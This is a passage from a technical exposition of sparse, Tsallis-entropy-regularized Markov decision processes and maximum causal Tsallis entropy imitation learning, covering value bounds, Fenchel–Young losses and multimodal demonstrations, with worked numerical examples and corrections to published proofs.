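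Suppose the three values in the running example are rewards and every action leads back to the same state, with γ = 0.9. Starting from zero, the iteration gives 1.045, 1.986 and 2.832, and converges to 1.045/0.1 = 10.45. The discounted value of the next state adds the same amount to every action's value, so the policy remains (0.7, 0.3, 0).

The fixed point V is also the optimal value. To show this, Lee and colleagues argue that an optimal policy must satisfy the sparse Bellman equations and that the equations have only one solution. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) uses a more direct argument that also covers states the agent never visits. For any policy π, let U_π be the operator that uses π's own probabilities instead of maximising over p. Then U_π x ≤ Ux for every x, because a maximum is at least as large as any of its candidates.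 By monotonicity, the inequality still holds when the operators are applied repeatedly, so in the limit V_π ≤ V in every state. The sparsemax policy attains V and is the only optimal policy, because the maximising p in each state is unique.

### Regularized MDPs

Little in these proofs is specific to Tsallis entropy. Geist and colleagues show that they work for any strongly convex regularizer Ω, a function of the action probabilities in a state that the agent pays as a cost. (A strongly convex function curves upwards at least as much as some quadratic bowl.) The value of a state is then

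Ω*(Q) = max_p [Σ p_a Q_a − Ω(p)],

which is the convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel transform, of Ω. The policy is the gradient of Ω*, meaning that p_a is the rate at which the state's value rises with Q_a.

To see why, suppose Q_a rises by a small amount δ. If the agent keeps its policy, its value rises by p_a δ. Adjusting the policy adds only an amount of order δ², because the policy was already optimal. In the running example, raising the first action's value from 1.00 to 1.01 raises V by 0.00705, almost exactly 0.7 × 0.01. Raising the third action's value from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves V unchanged, because that action's probability stays at zero.

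The familiar models are then special cases:

| Regularizer Ω | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maximum | Greedy, with ties unresolved |
| −α × Shannon entropy | α × log-sum-exp | Softmax |
| α × divergence from the uniform policy | Mellowmax | Softmax |
| −α × Tsallis entropy, q = 2 | α × spmax | Sparsemax |

The theory doesn't cover the first row, the original MDP, because Ω = 0 is not strongly convex. Mellowmax is the log-sum-exp with an average in place of the sum. Its regularizer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform policy, is the negative Shannon entropy plus log n. The added constant lowers the value by α log n in each state but doesn't affect the policy. In the running example, the value falls from 1.304 to 0.754, below the true maximum of 1, while the softmax probabilities stay the same. A regularized value therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant, so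 a fair comparison of two models uses the real returns of their policies.

Geist and colleagues also analyse the effect of errors in a family of algorithms that alternate between improving the policy and applying its evaluation operator m times. Setting m = 1 gives value iteration, and an unlimited m gives policy iteration. If each evaluation is wrong by at most ε in any state, the resulting policy eventually falls short of the regularized optimum by at most 2γε/(1−γ)², or 180ε when γ = 0.9. The bound is the same without regularization, so regularizing doesn't weaken this guarantee. But as they point out, the theory doesn't explain why regularized algorithms often perform better in practice.

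A fixed regularizer also changes the solution. To recover the original optimum, Geist and colleagues consider instead penalizing how far the policy moves between iterations. With exact updates, their bound on the average shortfall over K iterations falls in proportion to 1/K, compared with γ^K for the shortfall under a fixed regularizer. In inverse reinforcement learning, the fixed regularizer is usually preferable because the randomness it gives the policy is part of the model of the expert.

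Later work has kept this framework. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the operator on Q instead of V and proves that it is still a contraction. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the same strongly convex regularizers to study agents that cannot observe the full state. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) relies on the contraction property to evaluate policies.

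### Bounds on the lost return

An agent that maximises return plus entropy will usually give up some return. Write J(π) for the ordinary expected return, π* for a policy that maximises it and π_sp for the optimal policy of the sparse MDP. Since π_sp maximises J + αW,

J(π*) + αW(π*) ≤ J(π_sp) + αW(π_sp),

and since W(π*) is never negative,

J(π*) − J(π_sp) ≤ αW(π_sp).

So the lost return is at most α times the entropy the policy actually has. With |A| actions, the Tsallis entropy in one state is at most (|A|−1)/(2|A|), and the discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1−γ). The loss is therefore at most

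α(|A|−1) / (2|A|(1−γ)).

Shannon entropy has a maximum of log|A|, so the same argument bounds the soft loss by α log|A|/(1−γ). Lee and colleagues obtain both results from the bounds on spmax and log-sum-exp. For a general regularizer, Geist and colleagues give the bound (U−L)/(1−γ), where U and L are upper and lower bounds on Ω (this U is a number, not the Bellman operator). Adding a constant to Ω doesn't change U−L, so mellowmax has the same bound as log-sum-exp.

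| Number of actions | Sparse bound, in units of α/(1−γ) | Soft bound, same units | Soft ÷ sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.303 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 6.908 | 13.8 |

With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and 1,000 actions, the sparse bound is about 5.0 and the soft bound is about 69.1. The sparse bound never exceeds α/(2(1−γ)), however many actions there are. This difference matters most for robots, whose continuous actions have to be discretized before these methods apply. Dividing each of d joints' movements into m levels gives m^d actions, so the soft bound, which is logarithmic in the number of actions, grows in proportion to the number of joints.

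In the looping example, with three actions, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 10. The sparse policy's return is 9.4, a loss of 0.6, and the upper bound on its loss is 1.67. The softmax policy's return is about 8.46, a loss of about 1.54, and the upper bound on its loss is 5.49.

Lee, Kim and colleagues extend the theory to every positive index q. Combining the general bound with the maximum Tsallis entropy, which da Costa and Modenesi give for k = 1, shows how the loss depends on q. For q above 1, the bound levels off at αk/((q−1)(1−γ)) as the number of actions grows. This limit becomes weaker as q approaches 1. With k = ½, it is α/(1−γ) at q = 1.5 and 5α/(1−γ) at q = 1.1. For q below 1, the bound grows as a power of the number of actions, faster than the soft bound.

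### From bounds to actual losses

These results are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not by itself imply a smaller loss. But the worst-case soft loss does grow with the number of actions. Suppose a single decision has 1,000 actions, one of them good and the rest all worse by the same gap. The softmax policy's largest loss is about 4.4α, when the gap is about 5.4α. The sparse policy's largest loss is 0.25α, when the gap is α/2.

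At equal α, the sparse policy's expected value in any single decision is at least as high as softmax's. If two actions in the support have scores that differ by d, their sparse probabilities differ by exactly d and their softmax probabilities by at most d. So the sparse probability minus the softmax probability never increases from higher-valued to lower-valued actions within the support, and it is negative for every action outside. Switching from softmax to sparsemax therefore moves probability from worse actions to better ones.

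This argument does not carry over to sequences. Lee and colleagues claim in their conclusion that the sparse model always loses strictly less return than the soft one, but this is false in general. If the reward is constant, neither model loses anything, and in some cases the soft model loses less. Suppose that α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that an agent chooses between a state with 1,000 actions all worth 2 and a state with one action worth 1.9 and 999 with very low values. The sparse policy goes to the better state 77% of the time and the softmax policy 99.8% of the time, because the large Shannon bonus happens to favour that state.

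The two models also differ when α is small. Let g be the smallest gap, in any state, between the true value of a best action and that of an action that is not best. The sparse model overestimates each Q-value by at most γα/(2(1−γ)), so every inferior action falls outside the support once

α(1 + γ/(2(1−γ))) ≤ g.

When γ = 0.9, this means any α up to g/5.5. The sparse policy then loses no return, even though it still randomises among tied actions. A softmax policy always loses some return if an inferior action is available, but the loss can be tiny. With two actions, it is g/(1 + e^{g/α}), which is 0.4% of g at α = g/5.5. This loss falls exponentially as α shrinks, whereas the general bound falls only in proportion to α. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how well the soft problem approximates the original one.

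### Is equal α a fair comparison?

All the comparisons above use the same α for both models, but this does not make their policies equally random. Halving the soft model's coefficient to α/2 makes the two policies equally sensitive to small differences between two actions. The soft bound for two actions is then 0.347α/(1−γ), not far above the sparse bound of 0.25α/(1−γ). For 1,000 actions it is 3.45α/(1−γ), still about seven times the sparse bound.

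The soft bound equals the sparse bound when the soft coefficient is α(|A|−1)/(2|A| log|A|), which is 0.36α for two actions and 0.072α for 1,000. In the example with one good action among 1,000, using 0.072α reduces the worst soft loss from 4.4α to 0.32α, close to the sparse policy's 0.25α. Much of the sparse policy's apparent advantage therefore disappears if we tune each model separately.

Two disadvantages of the soft model remain. The right coefficient now depends on the number of actions, which may reflect only how finely someone divided a continuous range. The smaller coefficient also exaggerates small differences among the good actions. If two good actions out of 1,000 differ in value by 0.1α and the rest are far worse, the sparse policy divides its probability 55 to 45, while softmax with a coefficient of 0.072α divides it about 80 to 20. This is harmless for an agent that only needs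 a high return, but it matters in a model of an expert who uses both actions.

### Experiments with a known reward

Lee and colleagues tested the sparse MDP on forward problems, in which the reward is given and the task is to find a good policy. Their experiments concern the bounds and learning speed, and don't test whether the model can recover a reward from demonstrations.

The first experiment uses unicycle dynamics, with a reward for approaching a goal and a penalty for approaching a point to avoid. It compares solutions to the original, soft and sparse MDPs as the action space is divided more finely. The sparse policy's loss levelled off, while the soft policy's grew roughly logarithmically, and both stayed below their bounds. This agrees with the theory in one environment, but α wasn't adjusted to the number of actions, so the experiment doesn't address the tuning problem.

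They then fixed the number of actions at 25 and varied α from 0.1 to 100, measuring the fraction of actions in the support. For the sparse policy, the fraction rose from 0.24 (about six actions) to 0.99 (nearly all of them). For the soft policy, it rose from 0.79 to 1.00. An exact softmax policy would have a fraction of 1.00 at every α, so some very small probabilities must have been counted as zero, either through a cutoff or because the computer rounded them. Lee and colleagues state no cutoff in the main text or the appendix. The 0.79 therefore comes from how the actions were counted, and the sparse figures may also omit some small positive probabilities. The fraction also doesn't measure how much probability each action has.

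The remaining experiments replace known transition probabilities with learning from experience. Q-learning adjusts an estimate of Q(s,a) after each observed transition from s to s′. The sparse version moves the estimate towards the target

r(s,a) + γα spmax(Q(s′,·)/α).

Sparse deep Q-learning approximates Q with a neural network and selects actions with the sparsemax policy. It computes the targets with an older copy of the network for stability, and it replays past transitions, giving more weight to those it predicted poorly.

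Lee and colleagues claim that the standard convergence proof for Q-learning also covers tabular sparse Q-learning. That proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which sparsemax exploration does not ensure. With α = 0.5, if a good action's estimated value starts at 0 and a mediocre one's is 0.6, the policy gives the good action zero probability. If the mediocre action's estimate stays at 0.6, the agent never tries the good action and so never corrects its estimate. Skipping actions with low estimates saves time when those estimates are right, but how often they are right in practice is an open question.

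The two tests are standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Inverted Pendulum the agent balances a pole, and in Reacher it moves a jointed arm to a target. Both have continuous actions, which the experimenters discretized at four resolutions. They combined three exploration methods (sparsemax, softmax and ε-greedy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε) with three update rules (ordinary, soft and sparse) and three values of α (0.01, 0.1 and 1). With DDPG, which handles continuous actions directly, this made 28 algorithms. They averaged each result over three random seeds.

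On Inverted Pendulum, most of the five best algorithms reached the maximum return of 1,000 within 3,000 episodes. Four of the five used sparsemax exploration and one used softmax. Sparsemax exploration also needed fewer episodes to reach a return of 980. On Reacher, sparsemax exploration did slightly better than ε-greedy after 10,000 episodes and reached the chosen threshold, a return of −6, in fewer episodes. None of the five best algorithms on Reacher used softmax exploration. DDPG did poorly on both tasks, which Lee and colleagues attribute to too few episodes.

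With only three seeds, some of the five algorithms selected as the best of 28 may have won by luck. The paper's conclusion calls the improvement significant but reports no statistical test. The evidence is stronger for exploring with sparsemax than for the sparse Bellman equation. The experimenters also varied the update rule but drew no separate conclusion about its effect.

An index of q = 2 may not be best for every task either. In their later MuJoCo experiments, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that the best value of q varied by task.

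## Fitting a sparse policy to demonstrations

The experiments above start from a known reward. To infer one from demonstrations, Lee and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on imitation, make one change to Ziebart's maximum causal entropy problem. They use Tsallis entropy in place of Shannon entropy:

maximise αW(π) subject to E_π[φ] = E_{π_E}[φ].

This is the maximum causal Tsallis entropy (MCTE) problem. Its solution is the policy with the greatest causal Tsallis entropy among those whose feature totals match the expert's.

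One example is a single decision with three actions and one feature, whose values are 2, 1 and 0. If the expert's average feature value is 1.4, the MCTE policy is (0.533, 0.333, 0.133). If the average is 1.9, the MCTE policy is (0.9, 0.1, 0), whereas maximum Shannon entropy gives (0.908, 0.084, 0.008). The MCTE policy gives the third action zero probability once the average reaches 5/3.

The coefficient α has less influence here than in the sparse MDP. When the policy's feature totals have to match the expert's exactly, α only multiplies the objective by a positive number, which doesn't change which policy maximises it. The features and the expert's totals determine how many actions the policy uses, and doubling α only doubles the recovered reward.

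### Changing variables

Lee and colleagues solve the problem over the visitation measure ρ instead of π, the same switch that Ho and Ermon use. Writing ρ(s) for Σ_a ρ(s,a), the entropy becomes

W̄(ρ) = ½ Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) (1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ(s)).

The feature constraint is now linear, like the flow equation, because it equates Σ ρφ with Σ ρ_E φ, where ρ_E is the expert's visitation measure. The remaining step is to show that W̄ is concave, which would make any solution of the optimality conditions a global maximum.

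Each term of the sum equals ρ(s) F(ρ(s,a)/ρ(s)), where F(x) = x(1−x) is concave. If we average two visitation measures, the policy in each state is an average of the two policies there, weighted by how often each visits the state. Because F is concave, F of an average is at least the average of F. Multiplying by ρ(s) and adding the terms gives the same inequality for W̄.

Lee and colleagues conclude from this argument that W̄ is strictly concave, but it proves only concavity. Strict concavity fails if we allow all non-negative vectors. Doubling every entry of ρ doubles W̄, so its graph contains straight lines.

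*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) provides the missing step in a more general result, which shows that any strictly convex regularizer of the policy is also strictly convex as a function of the visitation measure. The proof needs a small repair because it starts from any two different non-negative vectors, and one could be double the other. The argument does work for valid visitation measures. If two policies agree in every state they both visit, they start in the same states, choose the same actions and so reach the same next states, which makes their measures identical. Two different measures must therefore come from policies that differ in some state that both visit, and the inequality is strict there.

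Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say their result contradicts a remark by Jeon and colleagues that strict convexity does not always carry over. The two claims are compatible if the remark concerns all non-negative vectors.

Strict concavity means the MCTE problem has exactly one solution ρ, and hence one policy in the states that ρ reaches. The optimality conditions need only ordinary concavity.

### How the multipliers become a reward

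The Lagrangian has a vector of multipliers θ for the features, a multiplier c_s for the flow equation in each state, and a multiplier λ_{sa} ≥ 0 for each constraint ρ(s,a) ≥ 0:

αW̄(ρ) + θ·Σ_{s,a} (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) φ(s,a) + Σ_s c_s [d(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) − ρ(s)] + Σ_{s,a} λ_{sa} ρ(s,a).

To find the optimum, we need the derivative of W̄ with respect to ρ(s,a), which is

B(s,a) = ½ − π(a|s) + ½ Σ_{a′} π(a′|s)².

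Now define q_{sa} = θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) c_{s′}. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

q_{sa} + αB(s,a) + λ_{sa} = c_s.

If the policy takes action a, then λ_{sa} = 0, and rearranging gives π(a|s) = q_{sa}/α − τ(s), where τ(s) collects the terms that are the same for every action in the state. If the policy never takes a, then q_{sa}/α ≤ τ(s), because λ_{sa} ≥ 0. These two cases give the sparsemax rule again, with q in place of Q.

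To find c_s, multiply the condition by π(a|s) and add over actions. The λ terms vanish, leaving

c_s = Σ_a π(a|s) q_{sa} + (α/2)(1 − Σ_a π(a|s)²),

which is the average value plus the entropy bonus. These are the sparse Bellman equations, with c_s as the value V(s), q_{sa} as Q(s,a) and θ·φ(s,a) as the reward. Solving the MCTE problem therefore also produces a reward under which its policy is optimal, though not the only such reward.

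The running example, with Q = (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), α = 0.5 and policy (0.7, 0.3, 0), satisfies these conditions. Here B = (0.09, 0.49, 0.79), so Q + αB = (1.045, 1.045, 0.495). The first two entries equal V. The third is 0.55 below V, which is also the distance from the third action's value to the cutoff of 0.65.

We can solve the problem numerically with the same loop as for softmax, replacing the soft MDP with a sparse one. Strict concavity also ensures that each θ has only one optimal visitation measure, so the difference between the expert's feature totals and the policy's is an ordinary gradient.

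### A forecasting game

The quantity B(s,a) has a meaning of its own. Suppose a forecaster announces the probabilities π(·|s) and the expert then takes action a. Half the squared distance between the forecast and what happened is

½ Σ_{a′} (1{a′=a} − π(a′|s))² = ½ − π(a|s) + ½ Σ_{a′} π(a′|s)²,

where 1{a′=a} is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. This is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts. With the factor of ½ it runs from 0, for a confident and correct forecast, to 1, for a confident and wrong one. The corresponding derivative of the causal Shannon entropy is −log π(a|s), the log loss, which has no upper limit.

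Lee and colleagues use the Brier score to interpret MCTE as a game. A predictor chooses a policy π as its forecast, and an opponent, called nature, chooses the policy π̃ that generates the behaviour. The predictor tries to minimise the expected total score, and nature tries to maximise it. They prove that the MCTE policy is the predictor's best choice. This parallels the result that maximum Shannon entropy minimises the worst-case log loss.

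As printed, however, the theorem requires the predictor's policy to match the expert's features and places no constraint on nature. In the robust Bayes theory of Grünwald and Dawid (2004), which the theorem extends, the constraint applies to nature. This makes sense because the feature totals are what we know about the expert, and the forecast has to work for every expert who matches them.

The difference matters in the example with features 2, 1 and 0. For an average feature of 1.4, the MCTE policy (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) has Brier scores of 0.173, 0.373 and 0.573 for the three actions. These scores are linear in the feature φ, with the formula 0.573 − 0.2φ. If nature must also choose a distribution with an average feature of 1.4, the expected score is always 0.573 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.293, which equals the policy's Tsallis entropy.

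Under the printed constraint, nature can take the third action every time, and the MCTE policy scores 0.573. The predictor does better with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which has the same average, 1.4, but a worst score of only 0.52. So the printed game has a different solution, and the theorem is false as stated.

The published proof does not use the constraint on the predictor. It minimises over π as if π were free, and its last line maximises W over all policies, with no feature constraint at all. The uniform policy would solve that problem. Moving the constraint to nature repairs the proof:

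1. The expected score is linear in nature's visitation measure and convex in π, and the measures that match the features form a convex, compact set. By the minimax theorem, the two players can choose in either order.
2. If nature chooses first, the predictor's best reply is to forecast π = π̃, because an honest forecast minimises the expected Brier score.
3. The expected score is then W(π̃), which nature maximises subject to the feature constraint. This is the MCTE problem.

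The guarantee concerns prediction. The MCTE policy's expected Brier total is at most W(π) for any expert with the given feature totals. The guarantee about return comes from feature matching alone, so it holds for every policy that matches those totals.

### Why maximum likelihood fails

Matching features and maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations are equivalent in the softmax model but not in the sparse model. If one demonstrated action out of 10,000 falls outside the sparse policy's support, its log-likelihood is log 0 = −∞, and so is the total for the whole data set. The total is also −∞ for every nearby reward that leaves the action out, so it gives no direction for improving the reward. Many demonstrated actions may be outside the support early in training, when the reward is little better than a guess.

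Economists face the same difficulty in models of consumer choice. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) notes that the log-likelihood can be negative infinity when a model gives an observed choice zero probability, and that the optimisation problem may not be convex.

The sparsemax likelihood is unusable because its logarithm is −∞ whenever a demonstrated action has zero probability, which happens when z_a ≤ τ. Convexity is a lesser problem. In a single decision, the threshold τ is the largest value of (Σ_{a∈S} z_a − 1)/|S| over all non-empty sets S of actions. Since τ is a maximum of linear functions, it is convex, so log(z_a − τ) is concave wherever it is finite.

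Using the Brier score as the training loss would avoid infinities, but the loss does not respond to the demonstrated action's score while that score is below the threshold. In the running example, the scores are (2, 1.6, 0.2) and the threshold is 1.3. A demonstration of the third action has a Brier score of 0.79, and raising that action's score from 0.2 to 1.2 leaves the loss unchanged. If the score of an action other than the demonstrated one is more than α above all the others, the gradient is zero for every action and learning stops.

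### The expert's shortfall

A better objective asks how far the expert is from optimal. For a candidate reward r, let J(r,π) = E_π[r(s,a)] + αW(π) be the sparse MDP's objective. The expert's shortfall is

max_π J(r,π) − J(r,π_E).

This objective is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for r. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it for general convex regularizers. If the expert is optimal for any of the candidate rewards, the minimisers are exactly those rewards. Otherwise, the minimiser is the reward under which the expert is least suboptimal.

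The shortfall breaks down into one loss per visited state. Let V* and Q* be the optimal values for r. The best possible objective is Σ_s d(s) V*(s), and the flow equation for the expert's measure lets us rewrite it as

Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s,a) [V*(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V*(s′)].

Now subtract J(r,π_E), which is Σ ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a) minus the expert's discounted regularization cost. The reward and the discounted next value combine into Q*. If Ω is the cost that the regularizer charges in a state (here −α times the Tsallis entropy), the result is

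shortfall = Σ_s ρ_E(s) [Ω*(Q*(s,·)) + Ω(π_E(·|s)) − Σ_a π_E(a|s) Q*(s,a)],

because V*(s) = Ω*(Q*(s,·)).

The expression in brackets is a Fenchel–Young loss, which Mathieu Blondel, André Martins and Vlad Niculae define for any regularizer in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*. It is the gap between the two sides of the Fenchel–Young inequality, Ω*(z) + Ω(p) ≥ ⟨z,p⟩, where ⟨z,p⟩ = Σ z_a p_a. For a strictly convex regularizer, the loss is zero only when p is the policy predicted from z. The loss is convex in z, and its gradient is the predicted policy minus the observed one. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) uses the same loss for the related task of inferring a linear objective from observed solutions.

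With Shannon entropy, the loss in a state is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's policy to the softmax policy. This equals −α times the expected log-likelihood, minus a term that depends only on the expert. Minimising the shortfall for a softmax policy is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, with the usual discounting of later actions.

A demonstration records one action at a time, not the whole policy π_E. The Tsallis entropy of a single certain action is zero, so for an observed action a the loss is simply

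V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

Averaged over the expert's actions, V* − Q* exceeds the loss for the full policy by α times the expert's entropy, which doesn't depend on r. A program can therefore sum V* − Q* over the demonstrated steps, weighted by γ^t, without the expert's action probabilities. The softmax version uses the same formula with soft values, for which V − Q equals −α log π(a|s).

The following table gives the losses for a single demonstration in the running example, in units of α.

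| Demonstrated action | Sparsemax probability | −log of that probability | Brier score | Fenchel–Young loss | Softmax −log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Third | 0 | ∞ | 0.79 | 1.89 | 2.41 |

For actions in the support, the Fenchel–Young loss equals the Brier score. For an action outside, it adds the distance from the action's score to the threshold, which is 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 for the third action. This extra term removes the flat region. The gradient in the scores is

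(0.7, 0.3, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3, −1),

so a step against it raises the third action and lowers the other two. A step of size 0.8 changes the scores to (1.44, 1.36, 1.00) and the policy to about (0.507, 0.427, 0.067), which already includes the third action.

The version in which every action leads back to the same state tests the whole identity. With γ = 0.9, the optimal objective is 10.45. An expert who always takes the third action has a return of 1 and no entropy, so the shortfall is 9.45. The expert makes 10 discounted visits, and each adds 1.045 − 0.1 = 0.945 to the shortfall, which also gives 9.45.

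For a linear reward θ·φ, the gradient of the shortfall with respect to θ is the optimal policy's feature totals minus the expert's. Minimising the shortfall therefore solves the dual of the MCTE problem, with θ as the Lagrange multipliers. If some θ makes the expert optimal, the MCTE policy is the same as the expert's in the states the expert visits. Otherwise the feature totals still match, but the MCTE policy has more entropy than the expert's.

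### Working with finitely many demonstrations

The identity uses the flow equation. The expert's true visitation measure satisfies this equation, but an estimate from recorded trajectories generally does not. If transitions are random, a small sample of trajectories may enter some state more often than the transition probabilities predict. The two forms of the objective then behave differently.

The first form subtracts the expert's estimated reward total from the best achievable objective. It remains convex in r but may have no minimum. If every state-action pair has its own reward and the estimated totals violate the flow equation, no policy can match them, and the optimiser can keep lowering the objective by adding ever larger potential-shaping terms to the reward. The second form sums V* − Q* over the recorded steps. Each term is non-negative and unaffected by shaping. But V* and Q* are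 both convex in the reward, and a difference of convex functions need not be convex, so the sum may not be convex even though the exact shortfall is.

Restricting the reward avoids the first problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider linear rewards whose weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1, and calculate how many demonstrations are enough. Suppose there are 10 features with values between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9, and returns are multiplied by 1−γ to put them on a per-step scale. By their formula, 19,173 demonstrations of about 42 steps each ensure, with 95% probability, that the learned policy's regularized objective under the true reward is within ε = 0.1 of the expert's. This worst-case number grows as 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

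Their theorem covers any convex regularizer, but it gives an explicit bound on the distance between policies only for Shannon entropy. Applying the shortfall identity to the learned policy under the true reward gives such a bound for the sparse model. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* shows that the sparsemax loss is at least half the squared distance between the observed and predicted distributions. So if the learned policy is within ε of optimal, its squared distance from the expert's policy, averaged over the states the learned policy visits, is at most 2ε/α.

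### Actions the expert never takes

If the features are tabular, each state-action pair has its own indicator feature and hence its own reward. Matching the features then means reproducing the expert's visitation measure exactly, so if the expert never takes some action in a state it visits, the learned policy must give that action probability zero.

A softmax policy can't give an action zero probability with finite rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the rewards that explain a softmax expert as α log π_E(a|s) plus any potential shaping. If π_E(a|s) is zero, the logarithm is −∞. The expert's policy still solves the constrained problem, but no finite multipliers correspond to it.

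The slope of the Tsallis entropy, B(s,a), always lies between 0 and 1, so a finite reward is enough. One that works is

r(s,a) = −αB(s,a), with B computed from the expert's own policy.

Under this reward, every state has a value of zero and the optimality conditions hold exactly. For an expert with the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0) and α = 0.5, the reward is (−0.045, −0.245, −0.395). Adding 1.045 to each gives (1.0, 0.8, 0.65). The first two are the original values of the running example. The third is the cutoff rather than the original 0.1, because any value at or below the cutoff would produce the same demonstrations.

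Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an even smaller example, with two actions worth 0 and 2. The expert takes the worse action 12% of the time under Shannon regularization and never under a quadratic regularizer. In the quadratic case, the finite reward (0, 1) is enough to explain the expert's behaviour.

The choice of loss also affects how quickly gradient descent converges. Suppose we fit the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0) with a step size of ½, starting from equal scores. Under the sparsemax loss, the third action's probability halves at every step, from 1/3 to 1/6 to 1/12, and is about 0.03% after ten steps. The scores converge to finite limits. Under the softmax loss, the gradient with respect to the third action's score equals that action's probability, so progress slows as the probability falls. After 1,000 steps the probability is still about 0.1%, and the score keeps falling in proportion to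 the logarithm of the number of steps.

Small samples often miss actions, even when the expert's policy gives every action positive probability. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time in a state, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100 visits to that state. A tabular softmax fit then diverges, even though the softmax model may be correct. The sparse fit stays finite, but it can wrongly give the action zero probability. Limiting the size of the rewards also keeps the softmax fit finite, but the fitted gap then depends on the limit.

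### Occasional mistakes

Real demonstrators also sometimes take actions they would rather have avoided. A finite loss lets the sparse model learn from such data, but it doesn't filter out the mistakes.

If the reward is flexible enough, both models reproduce the observed frequencies. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* proves this property, called Fisher consistency, for a broad class of entropies. Suppose the expert takes the third action by mistake once in 100 choices, giving frequencies of (0.69, 0.30, 0.01). The fitted sparse policy then gives the third action a probability of 1% instead of exactly zero.

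The two models give very different estimates of how bad the mistake was. Softmax puts the third action α log(0.69/0.01) ≈ 4.2α below the best one. Sparsemax puts it only 0.68α below, because differences in score are α times the differences in probability. If the mistake happened once in a million choices, the gap would be about 13.5α for softmax but still only 0.7α for sparsemax. In the sparse model, every action with positive probability is within α of the best. A flexible sparse model fitted to data with a single recorded collision can therefore score crashing only slightly below safe driving.

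A less flexible reward can't adjust to each mistake separately, and in this case the sparsemax and softmax losses behave alike. If the third action's score in the running example were −10, one demonstration of that action would add 12.1 to the sparsemax loss or 12.5 to the softmax loss. Both losses grow linearly with the gap in scores, so a few very bad mistakes can outweigh many ordinary demonstrations. The Brier score would cap the loss from each demonstration at 1, but it brings back the flat regions.

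Another option is to model the mistakes explicitly, by assuming that the demonstrator picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the sparse policy. With ε = 3% and three actions, the third action in the running example has a probability of 1%. Its log loss is then 4.6 instead of infinity, and its reward can stay well below the cutoff. Maximum likelihood becomes usable again, but the objective is no longer convex, and the gradient again does nothing to bring an action outside the support into it. The method also requires choosing ε or estimating it from the same demonstrations.

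## Demonstrations with several good actions

Demonstrations are multimodal if the expert's action distribution has more than one peak, or mode, in some states. For example, a driver might pass slow cars sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If there are only a few possible actions, the model just has to put probability on two of them. But steering is continuous, and a single Gaussian fitted to both manoeuvres has its peak between them.

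### One Gaussian for two manoeuvres

Suppose that a = −1 means passing the slow car on the left and a = 1 means passing it on the right. The expert does each half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. A Gaussian policy fitted by maximum likelihood takes the mean and variance of the data, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the car blocks every action between −0.5 and 0.5, this policy hits it 38% of the time. Regression with squared error hits the car every time, because its best prediction is the mean. *MARS Policy* (2026) calls this mode averaging and notes that the averaged action can be physically infeasible.

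Learning from rewards can produce the same failure. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent with a Gaussian policy started midway between symmetrically placed goals. The policy averaged the opposite directions, so the agent hardly moved.

Adversarial imitation tends instead to learn only some of the expert's good actions. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than maximising the likelihood. In the steering example, the divergence from the expert is about 0.40 for the wide Gaussian and about 0.22 for a narrow Gaussian over just one of the manoeuvres. A Gaussian policy therefore does better on GAIL's objective by passing on one side only. This policy avoids the car and can earn as much reward as the expert, so its return doesn't show that half of the expert's behaviour is missing.

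### Several good actions or several tasks

Demonstrations can also have several modes because they come from different tasks. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations with different goals from demonstrations that take different paths to the same goal.

The difference matters because a policy π(a|s) depends only on the current state. For example, one group of couriers turns left at a first junction to collect a parcel and left again at a second junction to deliver it, while another group turns right both times. If the state records only the courier's position, the policy that best fits the data turns left half the time at each junction, independently, so it takes the parcel to the wrong customer on half of its trips. A single reward fitted to both groups has the same defect, since it makes left and right equally good at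 the second junction whatever the courier is carrying. Adding which parcel the courier is carrying to the state would solve the problem.

When the state does not identify the task, methods usually infer a hidden label, called a latent code, for each demonstration, and the policy keeps the same code for a whole trajectory. Lee and colleagues designed MCTEIL (maximum causal Tsallis entropy imitation learning) for the simpler case of one task with several good actions. They say it could be extended to several tasks but did not test this.

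### How the support changes from state to state

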